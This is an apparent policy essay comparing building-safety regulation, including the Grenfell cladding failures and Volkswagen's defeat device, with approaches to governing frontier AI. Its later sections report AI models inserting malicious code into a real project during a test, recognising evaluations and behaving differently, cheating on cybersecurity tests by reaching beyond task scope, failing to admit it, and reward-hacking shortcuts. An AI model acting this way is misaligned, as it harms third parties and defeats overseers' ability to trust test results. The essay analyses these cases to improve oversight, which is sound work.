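In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body authorised by the government would verify that developers who join meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model couldn't sue its developer. Ball favours assessing whole companies rather than individual models, because models change constantly and a company's practices affect all of them.

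Both proposals let the regulated company choose its checker, an arrangement Hackitt's panel wants to abolish. A private regulator gains clients by being cheap and undemanding as well as by being good. Hadfield accepts this and relies on licensing to limit it, since a regulator that took bribes or failed to achieve the outcomes the government sets would lose its licence, and with it all its business. She also expects competitors to report each other's failings, and would add rules on conflicts of interest.

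The threat works only if the government is likely enough to catch a lenient regulator. Suppose leniency adds €2 million a year to the regulator's profit, and losing the licence would cost it €20 million. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of detection is above 10 per cent a year. With car safety, the government could count crashes and would soon notice leniency. AI catastrophes are so rare that a lenient regulator could have a perfect record for decades, so officials would have to examine its tests and repeat some of them. That takes much of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield argues that supervising a few private regulators would still be easier than supervising the developers directly. That is probably right, though UKAS also had only a few testing and certification bodies to watch in this field.

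The threat to withdraw a private regulator's licence is also credible only if someone else can take on its clients. When private building control firms such as the Assent Group closed, English councils had to take over their unfinished projects without time to recruit. If two private regulators employed most of the world's qualified AI evaluators, a government might hesitate to close either.

The panel's remedy would carry over quite well. A public body could assign each developer to a licensed regulator and set the fee, so that regulators could no longer attract clients by being lenient. This would reduce competition, but the private regulators could still win a larger share of assignments by finding problems that others had missed. Assignment matters even more under Ball's scheme, because a lax certificate would also take away the victims' right to sue. In New Zealand, owners at least kept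 that right for ten years, even if the people they sued often had no money.

### What to do with too few evaluators

Deemed-to-satisfy solutions are one way to save scarce expertise. Suppose a regulator has 15 reviewers who each work 40 weeks a year, or 600 reviewer-weeks in total. Developers release 40 models that year, each with one argument about theft and one about misuse. A proper review of an argument takes ten reviewer-weeks, so the 80 arguments need 800. To review them all, the regulator would have to cut each review to seven and a half weeks, and quality would probably fall most for the arguments with the most complicated evidence.

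If the regulator instead publishes a list of security measures and a reviewer can check each release against it in one week, security takes 40 weeks. That leaves 560 weeks for misuse, or 14 weeks for each argument. Using a list for security, the better-understood problem, therefore gives the same reviewers more time to examine misuse carefully.

A shortage of reviewers could also tempt a regulator to publish a deemed-to-satisfy solution for misuse risk before anyone knows what it should contain, because checking a list takes less work. New Zealand's deemed-to-satisfy solution for untreated timber was easy to check, but the timber rotted in houses that leaked. Where there are too few reviewers and no sound deemed-to-satisfy solution, it would be safer to make developers wait for review or to limit the release to vetted users, even though companies will object to the delay.

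The same experts also have to keep the list up to date. In the example, the regulator can spend up to 160 weeks a year on revisions and still have the ten weeks it needs for each misuse argument.

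## How approved solutions become outdated

An approved solution can become outdated in two ways. It may stay approved after it stops being safe or is found never to have been safe. Or it may stay safe while engineers invent something better, which few designers use because the approved solution is much easier to get past a council. The harm in the second case is less visible, because nobody investigates a building for being less safe than it could have been.

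### The Class 0 rating

England's Approved Document B accepted a surface rating called Class 0 for cladding on tall buildings. A product could qualify through laboratory tests on small samples, which measured how flame spread over the surface and how much heat the sample gave off. But a panel on a real tower has joints, cut edges and a cavity behind it, all of which a fire can reach. If the panel is a layer of plastic between two sheets of aluminium, applying a small flame to its face mostly tests the aluminium.

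The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which advised the government on fire, recognised this weakness after a 1991 fire at Knowsley Heights, a tower block in Merseyside. BRE saw that small-scale tests couldn't show how a complete wall would behave, but it did not tell the government, even informally. Its report on the fire missed important causes, as did its reports on fires at Garnock Court in 1999 and The Edge in 2005. These reports gave officials the false impression that the guidance was working.

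The next warning came publicly in December 1999, when a parliamentary committee said that it shouldn't take a fatal fire to make the government reduce the risks of some cladding systems. The committee recommended that a newly developed large-scale test replace the existing requirements for cladding in Approved Document B, which would have ended Class 0. The department in charge of building regulations neither made the change nor kept the recommendation under review. Officials later accepted the large-scale test as another way to comply, but designers could still look up a surface rating instead.

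In a large-scale test in 2001, aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later fitted to Grenfell Tower, burned violently. Their surface rating had not revealed this danger. BRE did not explain it clearly to the department, which did not publish the result, warn the industry or try to find out how many buildings had such panels. An architect choosing cladding ten years later could look up its Class 0 rating but had no way to learn about the test.

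The department reviewed Approved Document B in 2005 and 2006, but the new wording on external walls was vague, and officials added some of it late and without proper consultation. After a fatal fire at Lakanal House in London in 2009, a coroner recommended another review. Officials did not treat this as urgent and didn't explain clearly to the minister what he needed to do. Between 2012 and 2017 the department received many more warnings and learned of several major cladding fires abroad. By February 2016 it knew that some people in the industry believed builders were routinely using these panels on high-rise blocks in breach of the regulations. Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after the fire at Grenfell Tower.

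### Why the warnings had so little effect

The information stayed inside BRE in 1991 and inside the department in 2001. In the last years before the fire, it stopped with one relatively junior official, who managed the guidance day to day. He did not tell his superiors about the most serious risks, and they failed to supervise him. After the government privatised BRE in 1997, officials also limited what the department could learn by asking BRE for a narrower range of advice and sometimes ending investigations before BRE had reached a proper conclusion.

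The committee's warning, by contrast, was public, but nobody checked years later whether the department had acted on it. The inquiry therefore recommended a public record of proposals from select committees, coroners and inquiries and the government's responses to them, with an annual report to Parliament. The UK government accepted this in principle and lists it as complete. Such a record would have made the 1999 recommendation harder to forget, but it wouldn't have revealed the unpublished test.

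Political pressure made matters worse. The inquiry found that after the Lakanal House fire, the department was so intent on deregulation that officials ignored or delayed even matters affecting people's lives. Manufacturers who misled the market about their products also made the rating look more trustworthy than it was. Officials may also have hesitated because withdrawing an approved solution casts doubt on every building that followed it, although the inquiry does not give this as a cause.

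Class 0 could remain in place without anyone deciding to keep it. Removing it required a researcher to report the problem, an official to pass the report on, and a minister to act. An expiry date would at least force somebody to decide whether to renew the approval.

### The "stay put" assumption

An approved solution that was once sound can also become unsafe. In many British blocks of flats, the fire plan is for residents to stay in their homes unless fire or smoke reaches them. This is sensible if walls, floors and doors keep the fire inside the flat where it started, which engineers call compartmentation. The inquiry describes Grenfell Tower, a concrete building, as largely impervious to fire before its refurbishment.

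Combustible cladding let flames travel up the outside of a building and enter flats through the windows, even when all the fire-resisting floors and doors were still in place. By adding it, the builders removed the condition that made the evacuation plan safe, though the plan itself had not changed. The inquiry concluded that new materials, new construction methods and the practice of cladding old buildings make effective compartmentation "a questionable assumption", and it asked the government to reconsider that assumption in the next version of Approved Document B.

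Designers can't easily check the assumption for a particular wall because the existing tests don't give them enough information. The inquiry also recommended new tests that would show whether a wall can support a given evacuation plan. The government expects to publish proposed changes to the guidance in 2027 for both recommendations.

Whoever approves a solution should therefore record what else must remain true for the solution to work. For "stay put", they would record that fire can't spread over the outside of the building, and anyone proposing new cladding would have to address that condition. A filter on an AI model may similarly depend on users being unable to retrain the model. If the developer later offers retraining as a service, the basis for the approval is gone, even though nobody has changed the filter.

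### A review that was out of date when it appeared

The government has since tried to find out where else the English guidance has fallen behind. It commissioned BRE Global's *Fire safety* (2025), which examined whether Approved Document B still suits how people design, build and use common buildings. The researchers surveyed practitioners, mapped the paragraphs that worried them most, and held workshops with industry experts. The survey identified 17 issues with the volume on houses and 15 with the volume on other buildings, and the workshops added 22 matters for officials to consider. BRE Global could not determine which were most important.

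Some of the issues rest only on what practitioners said, so the list doesn't prove that the guidance is unsafe on every point it covers. Still, the project shows how hard it is to keep up. Its survey covered the 2019 edition with the 2020 amendments. By the time the summary appeared in December 2025, officials had issued further sets of amendments, some of which would not take effect until 2026 or 2029. BRE Global calls its work a snapshot and recommends repeated reviews, supported by constant monitoring of new developments.

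Amending a document often does not replace reviewing it. Officials amended Approved Document B several times between 1991 and 2017 without removing Class 0.

### How a recipe keeps out better methods

Following an approved solution requires little proof, but a designer who departs from it must pay for tests, calculations and an engineer's time. This can keep a better product off the market. In a hypothetical case, a new type of wall is safer than the approved one and saves £20,000 per building, but proving that it complies costs £60,000, so no single owner will pay for the proof. If ten owners shared one proof, each would pay £6,000 and come out £14,000 ahead, but someone has to pay first, and a council may ask for fresh evidence on the next site anyway.

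Economists have been able to study this through American building codes because each local government could decide which techniques to permit. In *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation* (1977), Sharon Oster and John Quigley tested which local characteristics were associated with permitting four new housebuilding techniques. Places whose chief building official had more education were more likely to permit them. The strength of trade unions and the size of local building firms were also associated with whether the techniques were permitted.

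The study can't rule out that well-educated officials tended to work in places that would have welcomed new techniques anyway. It also measured whether builders were allowed to use new techniques, not whether they did, and its results are half a century old. But the results suggest that how fast a new technique spreads depends on the official who reads the code as well as on the code itself. Faster adoption isn't always better, since New Zealand's more open code also allowed the claddings that leaked.

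The cost of proof may be less of a problem in frontier AI, because a few large developers could each spread it over many models. The European Commission's Code of Practice also gives developers a reason to update their safeguards. A recital recognises that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and companies must keep their safety frameworks at that level. A developer that keeps an older safeguard after rivals adopt a better one may therefore fall short. But this helps only after somebody has tried the better safeguard, and in security, a company that departs from a listed measure has to write a justification that companies using the measure do not.

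### How compute thresholds aged

Lawmakers needed a quick way to tell which AI models to regulate, and several chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute is attractive because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts. But compute stands in for capability, which stands in for risk, so a definition based on compute can easily stop serving its purpose. For example, better algorithms allow developers to train highly capable models with less compute than the legal threshold.

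In July 2025 the chairs of the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter wrote that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may have been right when the Act passed, because it then applied to a handful of models. They warned that it could soon cover hundreds. An AI Office with too few reviewers would then have to spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier. The chairs listed several remedies, including a higher threshold, thresholds based on capability, and a fast procedure for companies to contest the presumption.

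A higher threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, would miss some of the most capable models in the world. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's training in December 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁵ would include many mediocre models, and any number in between would make both mistakes to some extent.

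If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁶ in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but a rule for models above 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, other companies can afford more chips and cross the 10²⁶ threshold with less efficient methods.

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If several of Anthropic's strongest models fall below that threshold, the company could release them without making the disclosures the law requires for each new frontier model. It would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded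 it.

Some drafters anticipated this problem. *Legal Considerations* compares two versions of Senate Bill 1047, an earlier Californian bill vetoed by the governor in 2024. The version passed by the state senate in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have kept the threshold at a fixed level of ability even as models needed less computing to reach it. The final version dropped the clause and covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, that condition exempts more models. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

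The EU's definition should become outdated more slowly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate an equally capable model below that threshold, and can amend the threshold. Both powers help only if the Commission notices that the threshold is outdated.

### Pretraining loss as a replacement

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms.

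But developers can also improve a model later through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different text, but the three Sonnet models come from the same company.

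Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, its ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI development it carries out. He warns that limiting loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. A combination would become outdated more slowly than any single number, but someone would still have to revise it.

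### Review cycles and the doubling of task length

How often that has to happen depends on how fast models change. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

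If the rate held, horizons would double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6) between two-yearly reviews, growing about 100-fold. A safeguard that testers approved against a model with a 27-hour horizon could be guarding one with a horizon of about 2,700 hours by the next review, which is well over a year of full-time work. A three-year cycle, like the nominal one for Australia's building code, would allow ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth.

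These multiples are not forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Time between reviews | Growth if doubling takes 210 days | Growth if it takes 135 days | Growth if it takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
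| Six months | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| One year | 3.3-fold | 6.5-fold | 10-fold |
| Two years | 11-fold | 42-fold | 100-fold |
| Three years | 37-fold | 280-fold | 1,000-fold |

A regulator who planned a two-year review cycle at the older rate would have expected task length to grow 11-fold, but it could grow nine times as much. Other data also show that the rate isn't constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Progress could slow again, but a regulator can still use the growth rate to set its review interval. To review before task length has more than quadrupled, it would have to do so every 7.2 months at the current rate.

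### Why task length doesn't measure risk

A hundredfold increase in task length need not make a model a hundred times more dangerous. A long task, such as moving a company's accounts to new software, may be harmless, while a dangerous answer about a virus might take an expert two minutes to write. The horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time. A 50 per cent chance of success may be useless in an attack that has to work at the first attempt, but someone who can try a thousand times can succeed with a much lower chance per attempt.

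The tasks used to measure METR's time horizon are mostly ones a computer can check, and progress on them may not carry over to work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If causing a catastrophe requires such judgement, the time horizon overstates how close a model is to causing one.

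A test with a fixed computing budget can also understate what a model can do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that such a budget runs out first on the longest tasks. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tested finished it until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A safeguard approved based on a test with a smaller budget would have been out of date from the start. A model already on the market can also become more dangerous simply because users spend more on running it.

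The risk of becoming outdated depends above all on the safeguard. Models' ability to complete longer tasks makes little difference to a safeguard they never interact with, such as a guard at the door of a data centre. A sandbox, however, might work for years and then fail completely when a model learns to find one kind of software flaw. Regulators would do better to identify what new ability would defeat each safeguard and test for it, using task length mainly to judge how soon to review the safeguard again.

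### How often regulators revise their rules

Building regulators would struggle to update approved solutions at any interval in the table. Australia's cycle is officially three years, but New South Wales won't adopt the 2025 edition until May 2027. At METR's rate, task length would grow another tenfold with each extra year of delay. In England, the inquiry asked in September 2024 for a revised Approved Document B "as soon as possible", and the government plans to publish its recommendations for the update in 2027.

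The chairs of the EU's Safety and Security chapter suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, that need not be as thorough as the original nine-month drafting process. Between reviews, they want the AI Office to issue guidance on new developments, and they would allow emergency updates with immediate effect only in very rare cases. A predictable date helps companies plan, and more frequent rewriting would take time that reviewers need to assess models. But two years is a long time when AI models' time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

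This timetable is only the chairs' recommendation. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice "as appropriate", but doesn't set an interval. England's department could also revise its guidance whenever it thought fit, and the history of Class 0 shows that such a power achieves little when officials feel no need to use it.

The Code relies more on revision by the companies themselves. A company must reassess its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. For its most capable models, it must generally update the Model Report every six months, a period in which task length would grow about threefold at the current rate. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. These intervals are much shorter than any building regulator has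 managed. However, the company judges its own framework, and what it learns about a listed safeguard does not change the list for other companies.

Emergency updates could close that gap if the AI Office used them early enough. A fatal fire would have justified one for Class 0, but the 2001 test might not have, since it injured nobody and few people knew about it. An emergency power is also of little use unless someone is watching the frontier, and the chairs wrote that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that this was nobody's job. They proposed a unit to do it, which is close to what BRE Global recommends for English building guidance.

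California's Senate Bill 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". This procedure is weak because the legislature then has to pass any change. The law already failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Age may not be the main reason the law didn't cover the attack, since it had been in force for only a few months and was narrower than the bill the governor vetoed.

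Even when a regulator revises an approved solution quickly, the old version may remain acceptable for a time. New Zealand let designers keep using the old version of its fire verification method for eight months after correcting it. At the rate METR estimates, the length of task a model can complete would grow almost fivefold in that time. Developers need some notice when a regulator adds a requirement, but a safeguard that testers have already shown to fail should not stay approved for another eight months.

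## How tests and approved solutions are gamed

Gaming means meeting the letter of a test or approved solution without providing the safety it is meant to ensure. Companies can game even a good test, so an approval can be worthless from the day a regulator grants it.

Suppose a laboratory tests cladding by holding a flame to the middle of a panel. A manufacturer that wrongly believes the edges burn no faster than the middle has made an honest error. A manufacturer that knows the edges burn faster, and puts all the fire retardant in the middle, has gamed the test. If it also tells customers that the retardant covers the whole panel, it has committed fraud. The evidence about Grenfell Tower suggests that a company can move from one of these to the next within a few years.

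### Celotex, Kingspan and Arconic

Most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower was RS5000, a board made by Celotex. To market it for tall buildings, Celotex wanted a wall containing it to pass BS 8414, the full-scale cladding test. One passed in May 2014. The wall included magnesium oxide boards 6 millimetres thick, which strengthened the cladding panels. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation tested with extra fire resisting materials, expert report says*, this was Celotex's second attempt at the test, and an expert witness reported that the magnesium oxide boards lay between the temperature recorders. Neither the laboratory's test report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned these boards.

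Celotex could properly have added the boards if the test report had listed them, because builders could then have put up the same wall. The report didn't list them, so anyone who followed the published description would have built an untested wall. The result stood until January 2018, seven months after the fire, when Celotex admitted "differences between the system as tested and the description of that system".

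Kingspan based its claims for its K15 board on a BS 8414 test of 31 May 2005. It hoped the result would cover every non-combustible cladding, so the test wall had a type of cement-based cladding that nobody would install on a real building. BRE, which ran the test, wouldn't extend the result that far, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a new version of K15 with different chemistry and small holes in its foil facings. The holes took up less than 0.5 per cent of the surface, and the technical director did not expect the new board to behave very differently in a fire.

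On its own, that could have been an honest error, although the foil's manufacturer had warned that gases from the burning foam might escape through the holes and ignite. In December 2007, however, a wall with the new board burned so fiercely that the test was stopped early in case the laboratory caught fire. Three more walls failed in 2008, and in a smaller test the new foam gave off about twice as much heat as the old. Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell the new board, and the inquiry concluded that it did so deliberately.

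Arconic made the aluminium and polyethylene panels that were the main reason the fire at Grenfell Tower spread so fast. Fabricators could prepare the panels for riveting or fold them into shallow trays called cassettes, the form used on the tower. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted panels achieved Class B in the European fire classification, but the laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Arconic dismissed the cassette result as an anomaly, ran no further test at the time, and told customers that both forms were Class B. It also concealed the result from the British Board of Agrément, which certified the panels in January 2008.

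Even the riveted result was doubtful. An Arconic manager later wrote that the company had achieved it by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry did not learn exactly what he meant. It noted, however, that the test used an air gap of at least 50 millimetres behind the panels, whereas later tests used a more realistic 20 millimetres.

Kingspan's second claim about K15 comes closest to gaming without hiding a test result. Under the English guidance, a composite product was rated Class 0 if its surface passed the small-scale tests. Kingspan submitted only the foil facing, fixed to a backing that could not burn, and claimed the rating for the whole board. One employee called this "a bit of a cheat". The company's head of technical and marketing defended it as a common-sense reading of the guidance, but the inquiry found it over-literal and at odds with one of the test standards, which was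 written for whole products. A testing firm had advised Kingspan to test the complete board, because the foam would probably affect how the foil behaved.

Most of the measurements in these cases were probably genuine. The Celotex wall and the 2005 Kingspan wall both stayed within the limits. An auditor who checked only the laboratory's figures would have found little wrong with either. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the tested product with the one on sale.

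### Volkswagen's defeat device

That comparison would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the company sold the same cars it sent for testing. Some of its diesel engines couldn't meet the strict American exhaust limits without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. The company installed software, known as a defeat device, that recognised laboratory test conditions and reduced emissions only during the test. Joseph MacDougald writes that the scandal broke on 18 September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency held a news conference and Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

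*The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes a similar, earlier case. In 1998 the agency sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines for failing to reduce emissions as the law required, and they agreed to pay $83 million. The paper puts the judgment against Volkswagen at $14.7 billion.

In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese argues that the scandal exposed a general weakness in performance rules. A firm can use the freedom they give it to find a cheap way to pass the test instead of a cheap way to cut pollution. Performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured", he writes, so he wants regulators to decide how they will monitor compliance before they offer that freedom.

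In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) urges caution about performance rules but does not want to abandon them. He asks regulators to examine the alternatives just as closely, including how they would enforce each one. The foil-facing claim supports his point, because Kingspan obtained its rating by taking prescriptive guidance literally.

### AI counterparts

All five methods have possible counterparts in AI, but the evidence for them is uneven. Some of the clearest cases come from chatbot competitions, where a high score brings publicity, rather than from safety tests.

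| Earlier case | AI counterpart | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Celotex left extra boards out of the description | Testing a version unlike the one released | Documented in a chatbot ranking; possible in safety tests |
| Kingspan kept an old result for a changed board | Carrying a result over to a changed model | Possible |
| Arconic hid the worse of two results | Selective reporting | Documented in a chatbot ranking; possible in safety tests |
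| Kingspan tested the foil and rated the board | Tuning a model for one benchmark | Documented in a chatbot ranking; possible in safety tests |
| Volkswagen's software recognised the test | Models that say they are being tested | Documented in safety tests |

Evaluators often test a configuration that customers never get, for good reasons. Anthropic says it is standard practice to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that protect its released models. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also switched off the misuse filters on an OpenAI model. This shows more of what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, much as a fire engineer might calculate what happens if the sprinklers fail. The evaluators disclose this, and the result is a conservative estimate of risk.

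The Celotex method would work in the opposite direction. A developer could give testers a model with a stricter filter than its customers get, and it could make the switch in minutes because the filter is software. Something similar happened publicly, outside safety testing, in April 2025. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, and released a different version for download. Meta's announcement called the entry experimental, but someone who saw only the ranking could easily have taken it for the downloadable model. This was also an example of tuning for a benchmark, since voters tend to reward a pleasant conversation.

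Selective reporting also occurred in the LMArena ranking. In a 2025 paper, Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score will on average be about ten points above the true level.

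A chatbot and an agent built on the same model might be the equivalent of Arconic's two types of panel. A developer could publish how rarely the chatbot helps with dangerous requests and leave out worse results for the agent, which can run programs and use other people's websites. Tuning for a safety benchmark would resemble the foil test. If a developer trains a model on questions much like those in the benchmark, the model might refuse 98 per cent of the benchmark's dangerous requests but only 80 per cent of new ones. The same gap can arise by accident, for instance if the developer trains on a website without noticing that it contains the benchmark's questions.

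### Results carried over to a new model

Developers already openly apply some results from an earlier model to a new one, as Anthropic did with its first sabotage report and as the EU Code allows for "similarly safe" models. This becomes gaming if the developer knows that the new model behaves differently and relies on the old result anyway.

New models can behave very differently. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated how common this was by placing eight models in 100 simulated exercises with a specified target and recording how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

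OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did so, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. A developer that had applied GPT-5.5's result to later models would have missed a serious change within two releases. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, which at first sight looks like a large improvement in safety.

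### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were also much better at recognising what the exercises were for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend, in only 2 per cent of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment 45 per cent of the time.

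A model that recognises tests can misbehave far more often in use than in testing. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20 per cent of the rest. Its measured rate is 0.1 × 20 = 2 per cent. If it almost never mistakes ordinary work for a test, its rate in use will be close to 20 per cent, about ten times the measured rate. A model that misbehaves 2 per cent of the time everywhere would get the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish the two.

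Awareness can also distort a result in the other direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, so the test overstates how often it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10 per cent.

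Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model has written that the setting is simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, but they were real. A sensible rule for approvals would therefore give the developer less credit for good behaviour if the model suspected a test, but would not excuse bad behaviour for that reason.

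The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the laboratory, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone planning it, because tests often contain odd names, suspiciously convenient clues or a website that doesn't quite work. A model's remark about being tested also doesn't prove that the remark changed what it did next. Researchers can tell that a model has recognised a test mainly from its written reasoning and its answers to questions, but they can't fully verify either, and a model might notice a test without writing anything about it.

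### A wall does not try to pass

Celotex had to add the boards to its wall itself, but an AI model can improve its own test result, and its training may have rewarded it for doing so. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. If a program marks the answers, a shortcut that passes gets the same score as an honest solution.

Suppose a model can solve 30 per cent of its training tasks honestly and can get a further 20 per cent past the marking program with a shortcut. The shortcuts raise its score to 50 per cent, so training will reinforce them. The developer could add a reviewer who catches a quarter of the shortcuts, and score each one caught as minus one point. A shortcut would still earn an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points, while an honest failure would earn nothing. The reviewer would have to catch more than half of the shortcuts to make them score worse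 on average than honest failures, and even then training would reinforce whichever kinds the reviewer tended to miss.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a route that the task should not permit. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert.

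More capable models did not generally cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that the details of training matter a good deal. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this behaviour may have come from real misunderstanding of the rules, and AISI uses "cheating" without implying intent to deceive.

How cheating affects safety depends on what the test measures. In a test of dangerous ability, successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator might demand safeguards the model doesn't need. In a test of whether a model can do reliable safety research, the same cheating could make untrustworthy work look good. AISI's staff read the records before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated the published figures. But reading the records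 takes time, and AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer can thus be the victim of gaming as well as the culprit. Kingspan's managers knew that the new foam burned differently, because an employee had told them in writing. An AI developer, by contrast, may sincerely report a good result that its model obtained by a shortcut. The approval is equally unsafe in both cases, although only the first calls for a fine.

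### Which route is easier to game

Recipes invite literal compliance. A recipe has to describe a safe product in a few words, such as "surface", and a manufacturer's lawyers and engineers can spend months looking for a dangerous product that fits the description. If they find one, it can be used on every building the recipe covers, although an outsider can sometimes expose the problem just by comparing the product with the wording. The EU Code's entry on output rate limits also invites literal compliance because it sets no cap.

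A developer proposing an alternative solution can choose test scenarios that favour it. Suppose a filter catches 99.5 per cent of plainly worded dangerous requests and 90 per cent of disguised ones, and the developer must show that it catches 98 per cent overall. The filter scores 98.55 per cent and passes if nine in ten test requests are plainly worded, but scores 94.75 per cent and fails if half are disguised. Neither mixture is obviously wrong, so a reviewer needs to know how real attackers behave to argue for one over the other.

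Tests of dangerous abilities are even easier to game than Celotex's test, for which an employee had to order extra boards. A low score benefits the developer, so it can game these tests by putting little effort into getting the best out of its model. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from inexperience.

Alternative solutions are probably easier to game in a single case, but deemed-to-satisfy solutions do more damage once gamed. In frontier AI, the gaming of alternative solutions looks like the more urgent problem, because developers write many of their own acceptance criteria and there are too few developers for a loophole to spread far. A list of security measures with exact figures would be harder to game than a long argument about misuse, provided that inspectors could look at the equipment.

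The most harmful practice at Kingspan combined the two routes. Kingspan presented a BS 8414 result for one complete wall to customers as though it approved K15 for tall buildings in general. The company thus used a single test result much like an approved solution, though no official had written one. Developers and regulators could easily do the same with a safety case if they gradually came to treat a careful argument about one model and one set of users as grounds for approving the same kind of filter elsewhere.

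### Full test histories

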